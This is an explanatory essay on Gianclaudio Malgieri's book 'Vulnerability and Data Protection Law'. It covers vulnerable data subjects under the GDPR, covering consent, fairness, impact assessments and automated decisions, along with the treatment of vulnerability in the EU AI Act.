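# Gianclaudio Malgieri's "Vulnerability and Data Protection Law" (2023)

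## Why does the book reject the average data subject, and what does it put in its place?

*Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (Oxford University Press, 2023) is a 304-page legal monograph by Gianclaudio Malgieri. According to UCLouvain's speaker's note for a workshop on the book, Malgieri is an associate professor of law and technology at Leiden University, co-directs the Brussels Privacy Hub and coordinates VULNERA, an observatory of vulnerable people in data protection. European law gives rights to the people whose data organisations collect and use, but lawyers usually read it as if each of them were an adult of ordinary good sense who reads the notices, weighs the risks and decides. Malgieri argues that few real people fit this description, and that existing law already leaves room for a more realistic one.

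The argument predates the book. Malgieri wrote a doctoral thesis on vulnerable individuals in data protection at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2020. In the same year, he and Jędrzej Niklas of Cardiff University published the article *Vulnerable data subjects*, which called for a "vulnerability-aware" interpretation of data protection law and sketched most of the theory that the book develops.

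### The GDPR and the people in it

The law at issue is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018. It opens with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purposes but are not binding on their own. The first recital cites everyone's right to the protection of their personal data.

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person, who is called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as an employer, a hospital, a shop or a ministry. It needs a legal ground for the processing, such as the data subject's consent or its own legitimate interests. National data protection authorities supervise the processing. Their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), wrote much of the guidance that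 lawyers still rely on. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) succeeded it in 2018.

Under the GDPR's risk-based approach, a controller's duties increase with the risk its processing poses to people. Article 24 requires measures that fit the "risks of varying likelihood and severity" to people's rights and freedoms, so a bakery with a list of phone numbers has lighter duties than an insurer that scores applicants on their medical history. Where a high risk is likely, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts. Malgieri's argument relies heavily on this approach.

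Malgieri and González Fuster (2022), in *The vulnerable data subject*, point out that the GDPR has no separate definition of "data subject". The term appears in passing, inside the definition of personal data in Article 4(1). A data subject must be a living human being, not a company, but can have any nationality or place of residence. Winau (2024), in *Book review*, reports that Malgieri reads this as universal, because it covers every living person, and dynamic, because whether someone is identifiable depends on context. But the definition does not distinguish between different kinds of people, such as a judge and a ten-year-old.

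### The average consumer moves in

The definition of the data subject is so empty that something else has to fill it, and EU consumer law already had a candidate in the "average consumer". Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this figure to the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, in which the EU Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to prohibiting commercial practices. That approach requires a consumer who can use the information. Later judgments described such a consumer, and the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) took as its benchmark a consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors.

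Under Article 5(2) of the directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Judges use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react. The test is not statistical, so they do not need a survey of shoppers.

Article 5(3) provides for consumers who fall below the benchmark. It applies where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and where the trader could reasonably foresee this. A court then judges the practice from the standpoint of the average member of that group. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, calls the provision a corrective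 mechanism. The correction is limited, because the vulnerable consumer is still an average, only of a smaller group, and all the listed causes lie inside the person. The trader's power matters in the directive's rules on undue influence, but not in deciding who counts as vulnerable.

Malgieri and González Fuster find the "average data subject" in the GDPR's history and structure, though the phrase appears nowhere in its text. In 1990 the European Commission, proposing the GDPR's predecessor, explained that information would let the data subject "weigh the risks and advantages" of the processing. The GDPR then added stricter conditions for consent, made transparency an explicit principle and lengthened the list of what controllers must disclose. These rules help only a person who reads the disclosures and reasons from them. Malgieri and González Fuster quote earlier scholars who say the GDPR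 treats data subjects as "rational actors that will read all privacy statements". This is a fair inference from the law's design, but it doesn't prove that the legislators had such a person in mind.

Critics object that the average person is an unrealistic figure. People make predictable errors of judgment, and as Hinrichs and De Hert relate, data-driven commerce makes it easier to find and exploit each customer's errors. Winau finds Malgieri's criticism of the figure as unrealistic "clearly justified". The other objection is political, because a supposedly neutral average may describe whoever already dominates. Malgieri and González Fuster suspect that the standard data subject was a man. They argue that privacy law has pictured women as people to shield from the effects of processing, while the person who reads the policy and decides is male by default. Part of their evidence is that the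 1995 directive used male pronouns, but they concede this was common at the time, so their claim remains more of a suggestion than a finding.

Malgieri keeps the average data subject but rejects it as the only model. Winau summarises the conclusion as a hybrid in which the GDPR recognises both the average data subject and one who is vulnerable in certain contexts. Two points support this conclusion. Consent is only one of several grounds for processing, so the law never relied entirely on informed choice, and the Court of Justice has acknowledged that actual data subjects are often uninformed. The 2022 article adds evidence from the text of the GDPR. Recital 43 casts doubt on consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties, and Article 21 lets people object to processing on grounds relating to their "particular situation", a phrase that would be odd in a law written for one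 standard person. The average and the vulnerable data subject thus become two ends of a spectrum, with most people somewhere between them and able to move along it.

### What the Court said in *Compass Banca*

A year and a half after the book appeared, the Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer has to be. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had presented customers signing for a loan with a contract for optional insurance, some of it covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority concluded that customers widely took the two for a single offer, and it blamed framing, a bias in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. It wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank offered other commitments instead, and in November 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million. The case reached Italy's Council of State, which asked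 the Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should go beyond *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, and take in the findings on bounded rationality.

The judgment of 14 November 2024 kept the benchmark but loosened it slightly. The Court never mentioned *homo economicus*. According to Hinrichs and De Hert, it reasoned that a "reasonably" well-informed consumer may still lack material information, and that a "reasonably" observant and circumspect one may still be subject to cognitive bias. National courts may therefore take bias into account, but the mere risk of it is not enough. Someone must duly establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affected the average consumer enough to distort his or her behaviour materially. The bank's method of offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not unfair in all circumstances,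 according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). Once an authority has established unfairness, it may impose a cooling-off period if no equally effective and less restrictive means exists.

Commentators differ on how much the judgment changes. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a consumer-law blog post, says the Court elaborated on the concept in light of the behavioural critique for the first time. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves and partly criticises the judgment, and reads it as allowing courts to construct the model differently. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a cautious update with a high threshold of proof, and note that the Court did not consider whether vulnerability might be a universal condition.

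The ruling supports Malgieri's argument in part, because it undermines any reading of the GDPR that borrows a perfectly rational person from consumer law. Consumer law does not assume such a person. But the ruling also shows that the average-person benchmark can accommodate much of the criticism made of it. If the average person already has biases, a defender of the benchmark can ask why ordinary human error calls for a separate figure. The case concerned unfair commercial practices, so it does not directly settle anything about the GDPR.

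### What the GDPR says about vulnerable people

The GDPR's text offers little basis for the idea of a vulnerable data subject. The word "vulnerable" occurs once, in recital 75, which lists situations in which processing may cause physical, material or non-material damage. One of these is the processing of data of "vulnerable natural persons, in particular of children" (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). Malgieri and Niklas infer from "in particular" that children are the leading example of vulnerable people but not the only one.

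Children are also the only vulnerable group with rules of their own because, according to Recital 38, they "may be less aware of the risks, consequences and safeguards concerned" and of their rights. When an online service relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent or guardian to give or authorise it for children under 16, though member states may lower this age to 13. Article 12 requires controllers to inform people in clear and plain language, especially when they address a child.

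Malgieri and González Fuster see this as a warning. The legislators never explained whether younger children's consent fails because they understand too little, the controller is too powerful or the consequences could be too grave. Member states then chose four different ages between 13 and 16. Worse, companies found it easier to say their products were not for children than to protect them. Malgieri and González Fuster call this the "Frosties effect", after Kellogg's UK, which responded to limits on sugar in children's cereals by declaring that Frosties were not for children. Similarly, Fanta's Belgian site barred under-16s from activities that need consent, even with a parent's permission, and TikTok declared that its service was not for children under 13. A few company notices cannot show how common the practice is, but the European Commission's 2020 review echoed concerns that many organisations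 ignore the possibility that their data include children's. This evidence suggests that labelling a group can leave it worse off.

WP29 extended the category of vulnerable data subjects beyond children. Its guidelines on impact assessments count vulnerable data subjects among nine signs of high-risk processing. They name employees, patients, the elderly, asylum seekers and people with mental illness, then add any case of imbalance between the data subject's position and the controller's. WP29's 2014 opinion on legitimate interests also treats the balance of power between the parties as affecting whose interests prevail. Malgieri and Niklas take imbalance to be the key factor for WP29, and the catch-all supports their reading because it covers anyone in an unequal relationship with the controller, whatever group they belong to. But guidelines are not legislation, and the GDPR's own text contributes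 at most "in particular" in one recital and "clear imbalance" in another.

### Is everyone vulnerable, or only some people?

An older dispute about who counts as vulnerable lies behind these texts. Research ethics and social policy have traditionally treated vulnerability as a property of certain groups, such as refugees, ethnic minorities or people with disabilities. This approach is easy to administer, but critics object that it stigmatises the people it names and can lead to harmful regulation of them. The American legal theorist Martha Fineman argued instead that vulnerability is part of the human condition, and that everyone is exposed to harm and dependence at some time. In Fineman's view, legal institutions are built around a self-sufficient, rational individual who does not exist, and should be built around the "vulnerable subject" instead. Ryan Calo made a related argument that information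 gives power over people and that privacy law protects everyone from that power.

Some critics of Fineman argue that the universal view of vulnerability overlooks the violence and exploitation that particular groups suffer. The view is also difficult for lawyers to use, because a category that includes everybody cannot help them decide who should receive extra protection. The same worry appears among the objections to the book.

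Malgieri adopts the bioethicist Florencia Luna's proposal to think of vulnerability as layers rather than labels. A layer is a source of weakness that arises from someone's status at a particular time and place. People can gain and lose layers, and several can overlap. Everyone can therefore be vulnerable, as Fineman holds, but some people carry more layers than others, which keeps the valid point in group-based accounts that some people are more vulnerable. Poverty, for instance, becomes a layer in a given situation rather than a label for the person.

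Luna also offers a procedure for dealing with layers of vulnerability. The first step is to identify the conditions that trigger a layer and whether it has a cascade effect, meaning that it triggers or worsens other layers. The second is to estimate the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. The duties that follow are to avoid worsening the layers, to eradicate them where possible, and otherwise to reduce them. A layer with a cascade effect deserves early attention because removing it may remove others.

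Malgieri and Niklas noticed that Luna's two measures, the likelihood of harm and its seriousness, are nearly the same as the likelihood and severity of risk in Article 24 of the GDPR. This lets them apply a theory from bioethics to the GDPR without amending the regulation, since a controller who assesses risk properly must already ask whether some people stand to lose more than others. They find a similar gradation in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which treats some people as "specially" vulnerable. In *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the court held that planning authorities should give special consideration to the needs of Gypsies as a minority.

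### Vulnerable in deciding, or vulnerable to the result?

Another tension is between vulnerability to data processing itself and vulnerability to its effects. People with processing-based vulnerability, which Malgieri and Niklas called decisional vulnerability, cannot follow the notice, freely consent or make use of their rights. People with effect-based vulnerability face a greater danger of harm afterwards, such as discrimination, manipulation or physical and psychological harm. Faisal (2024), in *Book review*, explains the difference by the rights at stake, which are privacy and data protection in the processing-based case and other fundamental rights in the effect-based one.

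People who are more vulnerable to harm from data processing often have no trouble understanding it, and the reverse is also true. A well-read adult with HIV may understand a clinic's privacy notice perfectly and still suffer far more from a leak than the next patient. Children tend to be vulnerable in both ways. The GDPR reflects this without settling how the two relate, since recital 38 concerns what children fail to understand and recital 75 concerns damage. Luna's layers do not resolve this tension, but they do not need to, because both kinds of vulnerability count and call for different remedies. A simpler notice may help someone who could not follow the old one, but it does not reduce the harm that a leak would cause the patient with HIV.

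### Why power is the test

If anyone can be vulnerable, the law needs a threshold. Malgieri sets it at a significant power imbalance together with a high risk to the person's rights and freedoms. Faisal names these as the two most important elements of a legally relevant vulnerable situation, while Winau says that specific imbalances in relation to the controller produce the higher risk. According to Faisal, such a situation depends on the data subject's characteristics, the controller's power and the mechanism that turns this power against the data subject.

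There are good reasons to base the test on power. The idea is already in WP29's guidance and recital 43, so it requires less invention than a new list of groups would. It also sensibly puts the burden on the party that chose to process the data and knows what it can do with them. Finally, it explains how a confident, educated adult can be vulnerable in one relationship and not in another, which a list of personal traits cannot do.

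The test's two conditions may amount to little more than one. Faisal reports that Malgieri judges whether an imbalance is significant by looking at interferences with fundamental rights and the severity of their effects, which is very close to measuring the risk. The book also seems to differ from the 2022 article on defaults. The article warns interpreters against assuming that "children are vulnerable", whereas the book, in Faisal's summary, accepts that children and people with mental illness may by default stand in a significant imbalance, while for employees and patients this depends on context. The default may be only a presumption that a controller could rebut, but neither formulation makes this clear.

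An example from Malgieri and González Fuster illustrates the test. A woman has precarious work delivering food for a digital platform, and her employer asks for her consent to read health data from her phone. She may fully understand the request, but she could lose shifts if she refuses, so her consent is hardly free, and she is vulnerable in the processing. The data could also count against her when the platform assigns work, which makes her vulnerable to its effects. If her residence permit depends on the job, that layer of vulnerability cascades, because it makes her more afraid to refuse, discourages her from complaining to an authority and makes dismissal more harmful.

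The same woman might buy a novel at a neighbourhood bookshop, where the owner offers to add her email address to a list for readings. She is as poor as before and her permit is no safer. But the bookseller cannot punish her for declining, knows only that she likes crime fiction, and could do her little harm with the address. Without a significant imbalance or a high risk, the GDPR's ordinary rules protect her as they protect anyone else. If the seller were instead a large online retailer that inferred from her orders and late-night browsing that she was depressed, and timed its offers accordingly, she would again be vulnerable in relation to it.

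## What would the reading change in fairness, consent and impact assessments?

The delivery worker's vulnerability matters in law only if it changes what her employer has to do. In chapters 5 to 7, Malgieri examines what the GDPR's principles, the data subject's rights and the controller's duties each require when the data subject is vulnerable.

### Three senses of fairness

Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner" but does not define fairness. Malgieri looks first to the fairness principle to protect vulnerable people, and distinguishes three senses of it.

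Procedural fairness concerns how a controller treats people. The controller should tell them what they need to know while they can still act on it, and give them a workable way to use their rights. This sense of fairness applies mainly to processing-based vulnerability. For example, a clinic that gives a ten-page notice to patients who read poorly may be treating them unfairly even if the notice discloses everything.

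Fair balancing concerns the result and compares what the controller gains with what the data subject gives up or risks. Malgieri connects it with power imbalance. Citing several scholars who think fairness exists to reduce excessive imbalances case by case, Malgieri and Niklas conclude that a controller must not exploit the factors that make someone vulnerable.

Good faith comes from private law, where it means dealing honestly and respecting the other side's reasonable expectations. The German text of Article 5 uses the civil-law phrase for it, *Treu und Glauben*, where the English has "fairly". Malgieri presents good faith as a hybrid that may address both kinds of vulnerability. When the online retailer times its offers to a customer's depression, a clearer notice would not fix the practice and the harm may be too diffuse to weigh, but no customer would reasonably expect a shop to use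 her low moods against her.

The book's headings phrase all three pairings as questions, and the senses of fairness overlap. An employer who disguises a health check as a wellness game is unfair in every one of them. Fairness is also a very open standard, less definite than the rules on legal grounds. It gives a regulator grounds to step in, but a careful controller can learn little from it in advance about what is allowed.

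### When consent fails, and when the law asks for it

Article 4(11) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Under WP29's guidelines, consent is invalid if any inappropriate pressure or influence prevents a person from exercising free will. Malgieri and Niklas infer that people whose vulnerability impairs the decision itself cannot validly consent. According to Winau, the book reaches the same conclusion from the principles of fairness and lawfulness. Winau finds the point clear but not new.

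If people do not understand a request, a controller may be able to fix the problem with better information. Under WP29's transparency guidelines, controllers should adapt their notices when they know that their users include people with disabilities or people who struggle to get information. Dependence is harder to fix, and a clearer notice would not help the delivery worker. The GDPR's system of parental consent does not transfer easily to adults either. Malgieri and Niklas see a parallel only for people who lack legal capacity, whose representatives may have to consent for them under national law.

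The EDPB went further in a 2019 opinion on clinical trials. It advised against relying on consent to process the data of participants who are in poor health, belong to an economically or socially disadvantaged group, or depend on an institution. This is broader than Malgieri and Niklas's test, because many people in poor health decide as well as anyone else. It also comes close to labelling whole groups as vulnerable, which Luna's theory of layers is meant to avoid.

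Consent remains valid for people who are vulnerable only to the effects of processing, and the law may even require it. The patient with HIV can judge a request to reuse her records, though a wrong decision could harm her more than most people. WP29's 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the principle that restricts the reuse of data for new purposes, says that controllers should in principle reuse health data, or data about children and other vulnerable people, only with consent. Malgieri and Niklas explain this as a response to dangers such as discrimination. The requirement makes sense for the patient because it gives her a veto, but it also covers children, whose own consent is doubtful. If someone is vulnerable both in giving consent and to the effects of processing, the controller must get a representative's consent or not reuse the data.

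### Legitimate interests and the right to object

A controller that cannot use consent may turn to another legal ground, such as a contract, a legal obligation or its own legitimate interests. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing for legitimate interests unless the data subject's interests or rights override them, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The controller must consider where its interest comes from, how the processing affects people and what extra safeguards it offers. WP29 also wants it to look at the effect on particular individuals, so processing that most customers would barely notice can fail the test because of its effect on a few.

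When a controller relies on legitimate interest, vulnerability adds weight to the data subject's side of the balancing test. According to Malgieri and Niklas, it may add so much that the processing should not start. Winau reports that, in the book, a controller cannot rely on this ground where vulnerability creates an overriding risk that the controller cannot mitigate. Good safeguards can therefore make the ground available. But an employer cannot avoid the problem with consent simply by switching to legitimate interest, because the imbalance that made its workers' consent doubtful also counts in the balancing test.

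The controller strikes this balance before it knows much about each person. Article 21 allows a correction afterwards by giving people a right to object to processing for legitimate interests or for a public task. When someone objects because of their "particular situation", the controller must stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds. Malgieri reads "particular situation" as leaving room to consider a person's layers of vulnerability. For example, a woman who has fled a violent partner has a far stronger reason than her neighbours to object to a company that trades in home addresses. The book also compares how member states treat the phrase.

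However, the right helps only people who know about it and can use it, and they must disclose the circumstance that makes them vulnerable. It therefore works better for the woman who understands the danger than for someone who never understood what the company was doing. The controller has to protect people in that second position before the processing starts.

### Which processing needs an impact assessment?

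WP29's nine signs of high risk include vulnerable data subjects, scoring, systematic monitoring and large-scale processing. A controller usually needs a DPIA if two signs are present, and one may be enough. National authorities must also publish lists of operations that require a DPIA, and Malgieri compares how these lists treat vulnerability.

The book sorts member states into four groups by how they treat vulnerability as a sign of high risk. The first takes a minimalist approach, the second requires another risk factor as well, the third treats vulnerability as a significant factor even on its own, and the fourth explains the concept more clearly. The same product could therefore fall under one country's list of processing that requires an impact assessment but not its neighbour's, although the general duty in Article 35 applies regardless of what a list omits.

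Under the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in 2025, common lists of the operations that do and do not need a DPIA would replace the national ones. The EDPB would have to draw up these lists, along with a template and a methodology, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned, so the national lists remain in use.

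If the reform passes, the EDPB will have to choose among the approaches Malgieri found. The list of exempt operations may matter as much as the list of risky ones. An exemption for a type of processing, such as routine customer records, could apply even to a firm whose customers are mostly in hospital or in debt.

The EDPB has already produced a template for impact assessments under the existing law. It adopted the first version on 10 March 2026 and opened it for consultation, according to Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all*, which also describes a patchwork of national tools, including French, German and Spanish ones. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* reports that national authorities should bring their own templates into line afterwards. The template is optional, and the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* leaves the method of analysis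 to the controller. A common template makes assessments easier to compare, but each controller must still judge how far vulnerability raises the risk.

### How vulnerability enters the assessment

For a DPIA, Article 35(7) requires the controller at least to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures against those risks. Malgieri uses this sequence as a model for finding and reducing layers of vulnerability.

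The description should already show who the people are and what the controller can do to them. Faisal reports three questions from the book that help here: whether the controller specifically targets vulnerable people, whether its techniques use knowledge of their vulnerabilities, and whether it has unusual power over them, for example because it can mine data on a large scale or make it widely available. The controller then applies the necessity test and removes data and operations that the purpose does not require, which may remove some risks before anyone has to rate them.

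At the third step, the controller identifies the rights at stake and estimates the severity and likelihood of the effects. Luna uses the same two measures, so the estimate also covers each layer of vulnerability. Malgieri prefers to measure "interference" with rights because not every interference causes quantifiable harm, and because interference comes in degrees, whereas a "violation" either exists or does not. An employer who constantly watches a worker interferes with her private life even if she loses no money and suffers no illness.

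Each measure should then address a specific risk. Malgieri and Niklas suggest special forms of consent or information for people who have trouble deciding, and regular audits to protect people whom a system might discriminate against. They argue that the DPIA can deal with both kinds of vulnerability because Article 35 covers the processing as well as its consequences. General safeguards such as encryption are not enough under this approach, because encryption may reduce the danger of a leak but does not help a worker who cannot refuse consent.

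The people affected may know about risks that the controller has missed. Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek their views, but only "where appropriate". The Commission originally proposed a general duty to consult them, which the European Parliament thought a "disproportionate burden on data controllers". Under WP29's guidelines, a controller must justify a decision not to seek these views, and must document its reasons if it seeks them and then disregards them.

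Much still depends on the controller's good will. Malgieri and Niklas concede that these duties may look like blank provisions that controllers can fill in as they please, and hope that codes of conduct, certification and guidance from authorities will limit this freedom. Enríquez (2024) is harsher in *A Personal Data Value at Risk (Pd-VaR) approach*, arguing that impact assessments still work as checklists and hypothesizing that controllers lack the training to estimate effects on data subjects. That lack of training is a serious worry for a method that requires controllers to understand other people's lives.

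### The last resort

Sometimes no safeguard is enough. According to Faisal, Malgieri argues in the book that a controller that cannot prevent the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities should avoid processing their data. Malgieri and Niklas give the example of research that tries to infer people's sexual orientation in a country that criminalises homosexuality. They say such processing may breach Article 5, either as unfair because nothing can correct the imbalance or as unlawful because no legal ground fits.

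Under Article 36, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if the DPIA shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend this by six. It can also use its other powers, including a temporary or permanent ban on the processing under Article 58(2)(f).

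The consultation is weak because the controller's own assessment triggers it. A company that rates a serious risk as moderate, or overestimates its safeguards, never has to consult the authority. The authority can still investigate on its own initiative, but by then the harm may have happened. Faisal criticises the book for treating prior consultation only briefly. The criticism is fair, because the last resort depends on prior consultation whenever a controller will not stop voluntarily.

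### An illustration: a debt-advice app

In a hypothetical case, an app offers free debt advice to clients who link their bank accounts and describe their problems in a chat. The company profiles each client to rank possible solutions, and earns a commission when someone takes a loan from a partner lender. Because the app scores people and many of them are vulnerable, it meets at least two of WP29's criteria and needs a DPIA.

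One layer of vulnerability is distress. Clients who arrive with a bailiff's letter may agree to anything to get advice, which makes them vulnerable in the processing of their data. Another layer is the lack of savings. These clients can lose their home because of a bad loan or a leaked profile, so they are also vulnerable to the effects of the processing. The layers can cascade, since a bad loan leads to more distress and more hasty decisions.

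The company describes the bank data, the chats, the profile and the commission. It then finds that it needs income, debts and bills to draw up a budget, but cannot justify analysing the mood of late-night messages, so it drops that analysis. It relies on its contract with the client for the budget. It asks for consent only to optional extras, and clients who refuse still get the advice.

Distress creates a risk that clients give up data without a real choice. The company rates this risk as likely but only moderately severe, as long as the data stay in the app. As safeguards, it offers a short spoken explanation and a human adviser on request. Clients' lack of savings creates a risk that the profile steers them into ruinous loans, which is less likely but severe and hard to reverse. To reduce this risk, the company removes commission from the ranking, audits whether poorer clients get worse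 recommendations, keeps profiles from creditors and deletes them when a case closes.

Suppose the company then plans to sell lenders a score that predicts how desperate each client is, so that the lenders can charge the most desperate clients more. A clearer explanation would not help someone who feels unable to refuse. Hiding names would defeat the purpose of the score, because the lenders need to know whom to charge more. The only effective safeguard is not to sell the score, so the company must stop this processing. The budgeting advice can continue without the score. If the company still wanted to go ahead with the sale, it would have to consult the data protection authority, which could ban it.

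### The missing threshold

The sale of the score is an easy case, but it is much harder to say whether the company may list a partner's loan first if it labels the loan as an advertisement. The label reduces the risk, but perhaps not enough for a client in a panic. A controller can follow every step of the book's method and still not know whether it may proceed. Winau finds that the book leaves open how far different vulnerability factors produce a high risk, and how much mitigation makes the remaining risk acceptable. Faisal similarly finds no "threshold of intolerability" for power imbalances, and no account of what a controller should do once it reaches one.

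Two years after the book, Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, took up part of the problem. They object that existing methods explain severity with words such as "gravity" and "intensity", which are only synonyms for it. In their view, interference with rights runs along a spectrum. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with private life, filming the person there interferes more, and filming the person at home through an open window is worse again. To place a case on the spectrum, they propose three sets of parameters:

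| What the assessor examines | Parameters |
|---|---|
| The breach of legal rules | What the law indicates about its seriousness, reversibility, duration, scope, other rules breached at the same time |
| How people perceive the breach | Views of society, of the affected groups and of individuals |
| Consequences in people's lives | Money, time, number of people affected, reversibility, well-being |

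The assessor rates each parameter as low, medium or high, then judges the case as a whole. Malgieri and Santos warn against making that judgment by arithmetic. For instance, a company that fails to tell people they can withdraw consent infringes at least four provisions of the GDPR, but all four serve the same purpose, so counting them separately would exaggerate the breach.

Malgieri and Santos's framework improves on the book's method. With it, the debt-advice company could explain why a lost home is more severe than a wasted afternoon, and a regulator could check its reasoning. But the framework still sets no threshold at which severity becomes high or intolerable, and it has no rule for a case that scores high on money and low on the number of people. It also leaves likelihood aside, partly because Malgieri and Santos think other scholars have already treated it more precisely. And since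 it starts from a possible breach of a legal rule, it fits less well where the processing breaks no specific rule but still endangers people.

The approach is also somewhat circular. Malgieri and Santos define vulnerability as a higher risk to fundamental rights, but they also let an authority give a breach more weight because the victim is vulnerable, so a careless assessor could count the same fact twice.

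Enríquez would rather use numbers, and proposes estimating risk from data protection authorities' past decisions and fines. This could help a company predict its own losses, but a fine is a poor measure of harm to the data subjects. Fines depend partly on the company's turnover, and in one of Enríquez's samples the average was about €230 million in Ireland and €321,000 in Spain, although the harm to people probably didn't differ by a factor of 700.

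Even if people agreed on a threshold, they would still have to decide whom the safeguards should cover. Winau reads the book as telling controllers to analyse situations in which vulnerable people are likely to appear, rather than investigate each person's weaknesses. This is sensible because a debt-advice app that tested its clients for depression to protect them would create a new danger. But Winau asks whether the safeguards must then apply to everyone, including people who don't need them. In many cases they probably should, since a plain explanation is little burden to a confident client.

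Winau's other question is more difficult: what should be done when different layers of vulnerability call for different measures? A compulsory two-day wait before any loan would protect a client who is panicking, but it could harm another whose electricity supplier will cut her off in the morning. The company could let clients skip the wait, but those who most need it may be the quickest to skip it.

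## How does the argument apply to AI?

The debt-advice app could rank its clients' options, and a lender could refuse their applications, without a person reviewing their cases. Malgieri and Niklas were already considering such systems in 2020, and mention software that detects anxiety and depression in children or predicts suicide. Two EU laws now apply to such systems. The GDPR applies whenever a system processes personal data. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates other products, with stricter rules for riskier uses.

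### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

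Vulnerability helps determine which effects are significant. In its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, WP29 accepted that targeted advertising usually affects people too little for Article 22 to apply, but this depends on how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, how the advert reaches them and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities. WP29 gives the example of a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans and may sign up and fall further into debt. The same adverts would merely annoy someone with savings. Article 22 can therefore apply to a system's treatment of one person and not of another, which fits Malgieri's view of vulnerability.

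In the book's conclusion, the heading of one section includes both the question "Vulnerable to what?" and the answer, "legal or similarly significant effects". Malgieri seems to use this threshold, which comes from Article 22, as a measure of effect-based vulnerability in general.

The exceptions weaken the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. People who most need protection from such a decision may be the quickest to click "I agree", so the consent exception is safe only if controllers also accept that vulnerability can make consent invalid. The Court of Justice closed a different gap in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the agency cannot argue that only the lender makes the decision.

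### From the proposal to the final AI Act

The book came out while the AI Act was still a proposal, and legislators later changed the text that Malgieri discusses. The European Commission's 2021 version would have banned AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group "due to their age, physical or mental disability". The ban would have applied only if the aim was to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

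The ban in Article 5(1)(b) of the final Act is broader. It protects individuals as well as groups, and it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody designed them to. Financial harm now counts too, but any harm must be "significant". The ban also adds vulnerability due to "a specific social or economic situation". Recital 29 gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. Galli and Novelli (2024) observe in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* that it is unclear whether a short spell of unemployment or a recent migration would qualify.

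The final Act refers to human vulnerability in six of its articles:

| Article | Who must act | Role of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b) | Anyone who markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Ban on exploiting listed kinds of vulnerability |
| 7(2)(h) | European Commission | A factor in changing the list of high-risk systems |
| 9(9) | Providers of high-risk systems | Possible harm to under-18s and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups |
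| 60(4)(g) | Providers testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions | Protection for participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability |
| 79(2) | Market surveillance authorities | Particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups |
| 95(2) | The EU's AI Office and member states | Voluntary codes of conduct on preventing harm to vulnerable people |

In May 2024 the book's publisher, Oxford University Press, ran a blog post on these provisions, *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. It notes that Article 3 defines 68 terms but not vulnerability. The post counts 16 references to the idea, whereas Galli and Novelli count 19, 12 of them in the recitals. The post mistakenly places the codes of conduct in Article 90 instead of Article 95, and at one point it cites Article 7(2)(h) as 7(2)(f), its number in the proposal.

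According to the post, Article 7(2)(h) is the most useful of the references. Before adding to the list of high-risk systems, the Commission must consider whether there is an imbalance of power, or whether people are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer" (the organisation using the system). The causes include status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, and age. On the post's account, this makes vulnerability gradual, contextual, relational and based on power.

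The text clearly supports a relational reading, but its link to power is looser than the post suggests. The 2021 proposal named an imbalance of power as one cause of a vulnerable position, which is close to Malgieri's test. The final text joins "imbalance of power" and "vulnerable position" with "or", so either can exist without the other. But the legislators also added status and authority, both forms of power, to the causes of a vulnerable position.

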